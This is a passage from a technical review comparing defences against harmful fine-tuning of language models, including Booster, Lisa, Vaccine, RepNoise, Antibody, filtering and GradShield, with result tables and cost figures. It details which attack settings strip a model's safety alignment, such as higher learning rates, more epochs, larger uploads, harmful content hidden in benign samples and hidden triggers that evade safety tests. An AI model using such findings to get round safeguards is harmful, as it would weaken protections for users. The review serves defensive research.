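| 150 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 33.6 |

With 200 harmful examples, Booster scored 25.5 when they made up a fifth of the upload and 33.6 when they made up a tenth of a larger one. The same change raised the undefended model's score from 61.7 to 74.0. The larger upload did more damage in all 15 comparisons despite its lower harmful ratio, though a few of the gaps are within the sampling error of about three points.

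So neither the harmful ratio nor the number of harmful examples predicts the damage on its own. A provider that judged uploads only by their harmful ratio would underestimate the risk from large ones.

The number of training steps may explain the difference. Each run lasted 20 epochs, so runs with 200 harmful examples always trained on harmful answers 4,000 times. But with batches of ten, the upload of 1,000 examples took 2,000 steps and the upload of 2,000 took 4,000. The one-variable illustration wrongly predicts equal damage, because its damage depends on the ratio multiplied by the number of steps, and that product is the same in both runs.

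The AdamW optimiser could account for the error. Because it rescales updates, halving the harmful share of a batch may reduce the harmful examples' effect on each update by less than half. The longer run also has more steps that include harmful data. If the batches are random, about 2,600 of its 4,000 steps contain at least one harmful example, compared with about 1,800 of 2,000 in the shorter run. This explanation is an inference. Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful score over the steps of a run, but more steps on the same data also repeat the harmful answers more often, so those measurements can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more repetition.

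The additional film reviews might also contribute, though they are unlikely to be the whole cause, because training on reviews alone hardly changed the harmful score. Ordinary safety training seems to have taught the undefended model to refuse too much, and its accuracy on the reviews rose from 85.4% with 500 examples to 94.6% with 2,000. Training that reduces unnecessary refusals might also make the necessary ones easier to remove.

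### Lisa's different result on mathematics

Huang and colleagues repeated both series with GSM8K mathematics problems as the customer's task. Lisa behaved differently there:

| Size of upload | Harmful ratio | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 40.0 | 34.9 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 17.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 38.5 |

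Doubling the size of the upload at a fixed harmful ratio quadrupled Booster's harmful score but left Lisa's unchanged. Doubling the harmful ratio at a fixed size raised Lisa's score by about five points. Lisa's results match the illustration's prediction for rehearsal of safe answers, that damage depends on the harmful ratio but not on the length of the run. The comparison is also the clearest sign in the *Booster* paper that a training constraint can limit damage that hardening only delays.

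The longer run also raised Lisa's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 11.8% to 16.1% without making the model less safe. Booster's model still scored higher, at 21.3%.

On film reviews, unlike on the other task, Lisa's protection weakened as the upload grew. Doubling the upload from 1,000 to 2,000 examples nearly doubled its harmful score, from 23.7 to 46.7. Booster's harmful score was at least 13 points lower than Lisa's with 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples, but Booster had no advantage at 2,500. It's unclear why Lisa limits the damage on only one of the tasks. The proximal strength was the same very low value in both.

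Booster withstood less customer training when Huang and colleagues built it with only 500 alignment examples. Its harmful score on film reviews was 67.3 after training on 2,000 customer examples, twice that of the standard version. After training on 2,500 customer examples, the score was 71.8, close to that of an undefended model with the full alignment data.

### Higher learning rates

For *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine, RepNoise, Lisa and LDIFS at five learning rates. They trained for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on GSM8K.

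| Learning rate | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 4.3 | 52.5 / 4.8 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.2 / 4.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3 / 14.0 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 56.1 / 4.8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 59.0 / 5.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 68.5 / 6.1 |
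| 10⁻³ | 79.8 / 23.3 | 75.5 / 24.7 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 78.5 / 14.1 |

Vaccine's small lead over the undefended model was gone by 10⁻⁵, and RepNoise had no real lead to begin with. Lisa and LDIFS still led by 15.7 and 21.1 points at 10⁻⁵, but by only 2.5 and 1.3 points at 10⁻³.

Huang and colleagues say hardened models fail because a higher learning rate makes it easier to undo the robustness from safety training. In their account, training constraints fail because each update can move the weights so far that the penalty no longer keeps them near the aligned model.

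Lisa's lead at low learning rates is partly an effect of slower learning in general. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Lisa's model solved 13.6% of the math problems and had a harmful score of 64.4. The undefended model had similar accuracy at 10⁻⁶, solving 14.0%, and had a harmful score of 70.3. So at similar accuracy, Lisa's harmful score was about six points lower, compared with 15.7 points lower when both models were trained at the same learning rate.

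LDIFS does worse in this comparison. It needed a learning rate of 10⁻³ to reach 14.1% accuracy, and its harmful score was then 78.5, eight points higher than the undefended model's at similar accuracy. On this task, dropping LDIFS and lowering the learning rate would have given a provider a safer model that was just as good at mathematics.

### More epochs

Increasing the number of epochs had a similar effect. These results come from the same mathematics task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, again with the harmful score before the accuracy:

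| Epochs | No defence | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 / 21.0 | 76.3 / 19.7 | 75.8 / 20.4 | 55.4 / 4.5 | 56.7 / 4.9 |
| 5 | 78.9 / 25.8 | 79.5 / 26.2 | 82.1 / 26.0 | 54.8 / 4.5 | 61.5 / 5.0 |
| 10 | 79.9 / 26.5 | 79.0 / 26.1 | 79.6 / 25.1 | 71.5 / 21.7 | 64.9 / 5.7 |
| 20 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 68.5 / 6.1 |
| 40 | 78.7 / 24.6 | 80.8 / 22.7 | 80.4 / 22.6 | 75.0 / 24.4 | 72.4 / 6.1 |

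After one epoch, the undefended, Vaccine and RepNoise models were already about as harmful as they would become. Vaccine and RepNoise had no protection left at this first measurement, so the test can't show a gradual loss of protection in either.

Lisa's harmful score and accuracy both jumped between 5 and 10 epochs. Before that, the model had learned almost nothing, harmful or useful. Both figures also rose together when Huang and colleagues varied the number of film-review examples. Between 2,000 and 3,000 examples, Lisa's harmful score rose from 54.0 to 64.3, and its accuracy rose from 49.5%, no better than guessing, to 91.2%. Lisa had the lowest average harmful score in that test, but largely because several of its models hadn't learned the task.

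With LDIFS, the harmful score rose by nearly 16 points between 1 and 40 epochs, while accuracy rose by barely one point. Its penalty evidently limited learning of the mathematics task more than it limited the harmful behaviour.

Huang and colleagues argue that customers need high learning rates and many epochs to learn their tasks well. In their results, the undefended model's accuracy improved only up to a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and changed little after five epochs, so a provider could cap both settings at those values without hurting this customer's accuracy. But the caps would do little for safety, since the undefended model already had a harmful score of 80.1 at 10⁻⁵ and 76.5 after a single epoch at 10⁻⁴.

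### RepNoise in its developers' tests

Rosati and colleagues reported much better results for RepNoise. They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 1,000 or 10,000 examples, all harmful, at several learning rates. The table gives harmfulness on their 0-to-1 scale at the lowest and highest of the three learning rates in their main test.

| Defence | Lowest rate, 1,000 examples | Lowest rate, 10,000 examples | Highest rate, 1,000 examples | Highest rate, 10,000 examples |
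|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 10) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Either more examples or a higher learning rate was enough to remove Vaccine's protection. Security Vectors is a defence applied during the customer's fine-tuning. It adds a frozen adapter already trained on harmful data, so that the model has less left to learn from harmful examples. Security Vectors withstood more data at the lowest learning rate but weakened sharply at the highest, and only RepNoise held up in all the settings tested.

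More of the usual safety training didn't help. Rosati and colleagues trained the chat model on refusals to 10,000 more harmful questions, but its harmfulness score after the weakest attack was 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the original model.

RepNoise had an advantage in this test because the researchers built it with the same examples they used in the attack. It did about as well in a separate test with unseen BeaverTails examples, so the overlap probably isn't the reason for its success. But when the researchers tried a wider range of learning rates, they got two low scores that don't show the model refused, because it no longer wrote fluent text at those rates, though the undefended model still did.

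Rosati and colleagues also acknowledge that higher learning rates, more data and a thorough search over attack settings can still defeat RepNoise. Harmless training may weaken it too. They trained the defended model on one of five harmless datasets and then ran the weakest attack. After training on four of the datasets, the harmfulness score was no higher than the 0.08 measured without harmless training. It was 0.27 after training on the fifth, CACAPO, which teaches a model to turn structured data into text.

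The starting model is a more likely reason for RepNoise's failure in the *Antidote* experiments than the amount of harmful training, since RepNoise works poorly on models without earlier safety training. The amount of training doesn't explain the failure, because RepNoise withstood a single pass over 10,000 harmful examples in its developers' tests, while the *Antidote* version had already failed with 5,000 repetitions at a similar learning rate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025), whose case studies included RepNoise and TAR, concluded that evaluations can easily make such defences look more durable than they are.

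### Six hardened models trained on harmful data alone

Zloczower and colleagues tested the limiting case in which every example is harmful. Besides Vaccine, Booster and SDD, they included three more alignment-stage defences:

- VAA gives more weight to the alignment examples that the model forgets most easily, and disturbs the weights during safety training.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn harmful answers while disturbing its weights.
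- CTRAP trains the model so that a step of harmful training would damage its ordinary conversation.

Each defence was applied to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The resulting models were then trained on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, making 72 runs in total. Each run therefore included 27,000 presentations of harmful examples, counting repeats. This is large compared with most of the ratio experiments, but training on a hosted service could reach a similar amount, since 1,000 uploaded harmful examples give 20,000 presentations over 20 epochs.

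The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how useful it is for the harmful request. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520).

A rise in harmfulness in every run does not by itself show that the defences failed, because a defence that let harmfulness grow by 0.022 would still be a good one. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three epochs of harmful training on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the choice of defence made almost no difference.

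The defences also did little to delay the rise in harmfulness. In most runs, it occurred during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. But the smallest amount of training that would defeat a defence can't be determined from these measurements, because the earliest were taken during warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing.

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But before the attack began, the defended model averaged only 42.5% accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr. Few developers would release a model whose accuracy had fallen that much.

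In some other runs, the attack itself damaged the model. VAA on Qwen3 ended with a harmfulness of 0.241 at the highest learning rate, but its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to random guessing. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but this drop in accuracy was too small to do that. Sometimes the attacked model's accuracy improved. With Vaccine on Llama-2, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7% while harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

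Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset. Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the model trained but not how many different examples it saw. They chose settings for four of the defences by testing for both harmfulness and ability, but took Booster and CTRAP from the last saved point of their training, so Booster might have been able to perform better. They didn't test RepNoise. Because no run included harmless data or a fine-tuning-stage defence, the experiment can't show whether LDIFS or Lisa would have done better.

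### TamperBench and tuned attacks

Defences often withstand less fine-tuning in outside tests than their developers report. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported that TAR's safeguards lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and other developers have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), the best defences last only several hundred steps in outside tests.

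TamperBench is a set of tools for testing open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings. They kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Searching over settings means that a defence's result doesn't depend on the luck of choosing one fixed attack. The limit on the MMLU-Pro drop excludes attacks that succeed only by ruining the model's general abilities.

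They rebuilt seven alignment-stage defences (Booster, TAR, SDD, T-Vaccine, CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune) with the settings from the original papers and applied them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Harmfulness is again the StrongREJECT score, averaged here over the malicious attacks.

- On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all finished within 0.04 of the undefended model.
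- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, roughly what random guessing would give. Even so, harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

A version of TAR released by its developers did somewhat better, lowering the worst-case score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The developers' version of CRL did not help against malicious attacks but gave some protection when the fine-tuning data was harmless, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 instead of 0.35.

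These tests assume an attacker who holds the weights. Hossain and colleagues ran a milder test that is more relevant to a hosted service. They limited fine-tuning to 64 steps, with 2% of the data harmful, and searched for the most damaging settings within those limits. They then tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR against that attack.

Tuning made a large difference in one case: with tuning, Booster reduced harmfulness after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Tuned Booster reduced it only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B, and tuned TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also damaged the model's general ability less than the version with published settings did. A provider that uses Booster with its published settings may therefore miss most of the available protection.

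Under the full-strength attack, the tuned and untuned models all scored at least 0.82. Hossain and colleagues had tuned the defences only against the mild attack, so this doesn't rule out settings that would withstand a stronger one. The mild attack used both a smaller share of harmful data and fewer training steps, so it's unclear how much each contributed to Booster's success on Qwen3-8B.

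## Combining the stages, filtering the data and counting the cost

A company that both aligns and hosts its model can harden the model once, constrain each customer's training run, and remove harmful examples from the upload before training starts. Experiments on combinations of these defences cover fewer conditions than experiments on single methods. In the combinations tested, pairing a hardened model with a constrained run has usually worked better than either defence alone, sometimes by a wide margin.

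### Hardening the model, then constraining the run

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with Vaccine and then used Lisa to train it on 5,000 examples, mostly film reviews. The harmful scores were:

| Harmful ratio | Vaccine | Lisa | Vaccine, then Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| 0.05 | 48.5 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 0.2 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| 0.3 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
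| Average | 46.9 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Adding Vaccine to Lisa lowered the score by six to eight points at every harmful ratio, although Vaccine alone gave no real protection here against harmful data. This reduction is nearly as large as Vaccine's advantage on clean data, which ordinary training on harmful examples removes but Lisa mostly preserves. The combination's score still rises with the harmful ratio, by 9.7 points between p = 0 and p = 0.3, compared with 8.7 for Lisa alone. Its accuracy averaged 94.0%, just below Lisa's 94.8%.

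Booster followed by Lisa did much better. Huang and colleagues tested this pair with GSM8K mathematics problems as the customer's task:

| Customer's upload | Lisa | Booster | Booster, then Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, p = 0.05 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 examples, p = 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 examples, p = 0.15 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 examples, p = 0.2 | 14.9 | 17.3 | 1.8 |
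| 2,000 examples, p = 0.1 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 2.0 |

The pair's score stayed near 2 when the harmful ratio quadrupled and when the upload doubled in size.

The one-variable illustration suggests a reason. With p = 0.4 and rehearsal of safe answers at weight a = 0.4, the model's weight settles at 0.50. If hardening also cuts the harmful gradient to a quarter of its size, the model's weight settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.20, however long the run lasts. So hardening, when combined with a constraint, also lowers the level at which the damage stops. The constraint may in turn help the hardening by keeping the weights near the region where Booster flattened the harmful loss.

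The extra safety came with lower accuracy on Llama-2-7B, which solved 13.8% of the problems on average with the pair, 18.1% with Booster alone and 15.6% with no defence. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2-7B solved more problems with the pair (61.1% and 69.1%) than with no defence (59.5% and 66.8%), and their harmful scores with the pair were 1.1 and 1.7. All these runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and at most 2,000 examples, so it's unknown whether the pair would remain effective under the harsher *Antidote* conditions.

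### Two hardening methods together

Adding Vaccine to Booster helps less when users train on more data, as one would expect, since both methods stop acting at release. Huang and colleagues aligned a model with only 500 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on uploads of five sizes, each 10% harmful. The combination's harmful score averaged 41.2 across the five sizes, compared with 45.1 for Booster alone and 62.1 for Vaccine alone. Adding Vaccine lowered Booster's score from 12.2 to 6.0 with 500 uploaded examples, but only from 71.8 to 68.7 with 2,500.

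Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar hybrid and reported a possible trade-off between less harmful answers and more frequent refusals. They aligned Llama-2-7B with each method for three epochs, then trained it for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the hybrid's answers a harmfulness score of 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But the hybrid refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Booster refused 50% and Vaccine 30%. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's disturbances mainly make the answers less harmful, whereas Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals.

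The evidence for this is limited. The test used ten requests, of which the hybrid refused two and Booster refused five. In a second run, the same hybrid refused four. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and the lack of an undefended model for comparison.

Their version of Booster was also very weak, with a penalty strength λ of 0.001. Booster's developers used 5 and found that even 0.1 had little effect. Their Booster-Only model was therefore probably close to an ordinarily aligned one. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about how the two methods interact.

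### Antibody: two stages that depend on each other

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, designed a defence whose alignment stage prepares the model for a particular kind of customer run. Before release, Antibody flattens the harmful loss with nearly the same penalty as Booster, but it recalculates the penalty's strength at every step:

λₜ = max(0, ξ − s·a/‖s‖²)

Here a is the gradient of the alignment loss, s is the gradient of the flattening penalty, and ξ is a constant, set to 5. When the two gradients are at right angles, λₜ equals 5, Booster's default. λₜ falls when the alignment step would flatten the harmful loss anyway, and rises when that step would make the loss steeper.

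Antibody also simulates a step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to refuse harmful requests. This is meant to keep refusals likely even after some harmful training, because the defence relies on them during the customer's fine-tuning run.

In that run, Antibody gives each customer example a weight. It compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal:

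r = log [P(customer's answer | request) / P(refusal | request)]

An example's weight is exp(r/τ) divided by the sum of exp(r/τ) over the batch, where τ is a constant set to 1. If a batch contains a harmless example with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −1, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05, whereas ordinary training would count them equally. A well-aligned model gives refusals a high probability on harmful requests, so harmful examples get low weights and have little influence.

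Because the weights in each batch add up to 1, this can't protect the model from a batch that contains only harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues tested ratios up to 0.25, where a batch of 16 would almost never be entirely harmful. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples and GSM8K as the task, averaged over three runs:

| Harmful ratio | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
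|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 10.7 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 19.1 | 19.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 1.3 |

Antibody's score barely changes. Its accuracy averaged 15.1%, between Booster's 16.2% and the undefended model's 11.3%.

The older methods' results are just as useful, because Nguyen and colleagues share no authors with the Georgia Tech papers. Booster was slightly safer than Lisa at p = 0.05 and 0.1, about level at 0.15, and 5.3 points worse at 0.25, a crossover expected from the delay argument. The crossover ratio varies by task. On film reviews, Booster was still much safer at p = 0.2, with a score of 14.3 against Lisa's 22.9.

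Nguyen and colleagues also found that earlier work, including the *Booster* experiments, used overlapping subsets of BeaverTails for safety training, attack and testing. They built three separate sets for their own tests. Booster still worked well on these, so the overlap can't explain all of its earlier success.

To see what each part of Antibody contributes, they added the parts one at a time at p = 0.2:

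| Defence | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flattening before release | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flattening, then weighted examples | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Both, plus training to refuse after a harmful step | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The changing penalty strength may not be an improvement. In this setting, flattening alone scored 13.0, while Booster, which uses a fixed strength, scored 9.1. On AGNEWS, however, giving Booster the changing strength lowered its score from 15.9 to 9.0.

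Most of Antibody's benefit seems to come from acting at both stages, because Booster followed by Lisa did nearly as well. With a fifth of the data harmful, the average scores over film reviews, news and mathematics were:

| Model | Booster, then Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.7 | 4.7 |

This also confirms the result for Booster and Lisa outside the group that developed them, and extends it beyond mathematics. Antibody's average accuracy was 2.7 points higher on Llama and about the same on the other two models.

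Antibody protects less well when training runs longer or uses a higher learning rate. On AlpacaEval, where the run lasted 100 epochs, its harmful score was 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa alone. On GSM8K, the harmful score stayed below 10 for up to 100 epochs but rose sharply at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the rate used in the main *Antidote* experiments.

### Filtering the upload

A filter lowers the harmful ratio before training begins. Huang and colleagues used the BeaverTails classifier to remove harmful examples from uploads of 5,000 examples. The classifier misses 7.71% of harmful material, so an upload with 2,500 harmful examples would keep about 193. If the filter removed no harmless examples, the harmful ratio would fall from 0.5 to about 0.07. The table gives this estimate for each upload, followed by the harmful scores Huang and colleagues measured.

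| Harmful ratio before filtering | Estimated ratio after filtering | No defence | Filter alone | Lisa alone | Filter and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 46.2 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 34.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 46.3 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 45.4 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 35.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 41.3 | 33.8 |

At p = 0.5, the filter and Lisa each lowered the score by about five points, and together they lowered it by 12.5. The aligned model scored about 34 before any user training, so the two defences together prevented nearly all of the added damage.

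The filter-only score drops at p = 1, although every example that passes the filter is harmful. Only about 385 examples remain, enough for roughly 1,500 training steps, compared with about 5,200 at p = 0.8. This is more evidence that the length of training matters as well as the harmful ratio.

The scores may understate the remaining harm because the same classifier filters the data and evaluates the finished model. The harmful examples that pass the filter are the ones the classifier labels harmless. A model trained on them may give similar answers, which the classifier would also tend to miss.

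Classifiers like this one also judge each example as a whole, so they can miss harmful content that is a small part of an otherwise ordinary example. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* found that two such filters blocked far fewer of these examples than openly harmful ones, and that Lisa only partly limited the damage.

### GradShield: filtering by effect on the model

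*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the developers of BDS, filters examples by their likely effect on the model's safety instead of by their content. It measures safety with a quantity, S, computed on a single harmful question. S is the model's score for starting its answer with "I", as refusals often do, minus its score for starting with "Sure".

Each customer example then gets a harmfulness score, which is essentially

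∇L · ∇S

where L is the loss on that example and both gradients come from the aligned model. Training moves the weights opposite to ∇L, so a positive score means that training on the example would lower S and make compliance more likely. For instance, if ∇S = (1, 0), an example with ∇L = (2, 1) scores 2 and looks harmful, while one with ∇L = (−1, 3) scores −1 and looks safe.

The whole procedure works as follows:

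1. Train the model on the full upload and test its safety. If it passes, release it without filtering.
2. If it fails, compute the harmfulness score of every example.
3. Fit one or two bell curves to the scores, use them to choose a threshold, and remove the examples above it.
4. Train the original aligned model on the remaining data and test it again.
5. If it is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it has become too poor at the customer's task, raise the threshold. After a set number of attempts, reject the job.

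Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 examples, a mix of dialogue summaries and openly harmful answers. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful. This rate isn't directly comparable with the harmful score.

| Harmful share of the upload | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
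| 10% | 95 | 1 | – |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | – |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

One round of filtering was enough for uploads up to 30% harmful, and two were enough up to 70%. At 90%, a quarter of attacks still succeeded after two rounds, so a provider would have to filter again or reject the job. Summary quality hardly changed at any ratio.

GradShield's advantage was clearest on examples that weaken safety without containing openly harmful text. With 100 of these in the upload, the attack success rate was 75% with no defence, 53% after filtering with Llama Guard (a content classifier from Meta), 29% with OpenAI's moderation tool and 1% with GradShield.

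The procedure depends on the safety test in its first step, which Hu and colleagues assume is reliable. They exclude attacks that use hidden triggers, which could be a serious gap. In Lu and colleagues' trigger attack, even the undefended model looked safe on requests without the trigger. Such a model would probably pass the test, and GradShield would then release it without filtering any data. Hu and colleagues also didn't compare GradShield with any of the five main defences.

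### Time and memory

Huang and colleagues measured the time and memory that both stages took with Llama-2-7B:

| Method | Alignment time (hours) | Memory during alignment (GB) | Memory during the customer's run (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.54 | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Vaccine | 1.06 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Booster | 1.86 | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| RepNoise | 2.69 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
| Lisa | 0.54 | 49.3 | 45.4 |

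Each customer run took about 0.10 hours, and Lisa's extra time was too small to show after rounding. Huang and colleagues measured the time more precisely in the *Lisa* paper and found that 1,000 steps took 125.1 seconds with Lisa and 115.5 without it, an increase of 8.3%.

These figures allow only an illustrative comparison, because they come from two papers with different set-ups. Booster adds 1.32 hours to alignment, while Lisa adds 8.3% of 0.10 hours, or about 30 seconds, to each run. Lisa's total overhead matches Booster's after roughly 160 runs, assuming that Lisa's safety steps replace some of the customer's steps. If the provider instead adds the safety steps on top, so that the customer's data gets as much training as before, Lisa adds about 20% to each run and the totals match after about 65 runs.

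Neither Lisa nor Booster adds much time for a busy service. Over 10,000 runs, Lisa would add about 83 hours to 1,000 hours of training, or about 200 hours if its safety steps ran in addition to the normal training steps. A provider that used both methods would need another 1.32 hours for Booster.

Antibody takes considerably longer than Booster followed by Lisa. In Nguyen and colleagues' timings, alignment took 1.00 hour with no defence, 5.09 hours with Booster and 5.81 hours with Antibody. Antibody also lengthened each customer run by 77%, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, while Lisa added no measurable time. Since the two options have similar harmful scores, Booster followed by Lisa looks like the better choice.

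GradShield adds almost nothing to a clean job beyond the safety test. If the model fails that test, scoring the examples takes about as long as one epoch, which Hu and colleagues count as a 25% overhead on a typical four-epoch job. But the provider must also retrain the model on the filtered data. If filtering removes a tenth of the examples, the total is about 8.6 epochs of work, more than twice the original job.

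The hardening figures also leave out the search for good settings. Trying 20 settings of Booster would take about 37 hours of alignment, not counting any test attacks. Lisa would add that much time across about 4,500 customer runs. A provider might also have to repeat the search for each new model.
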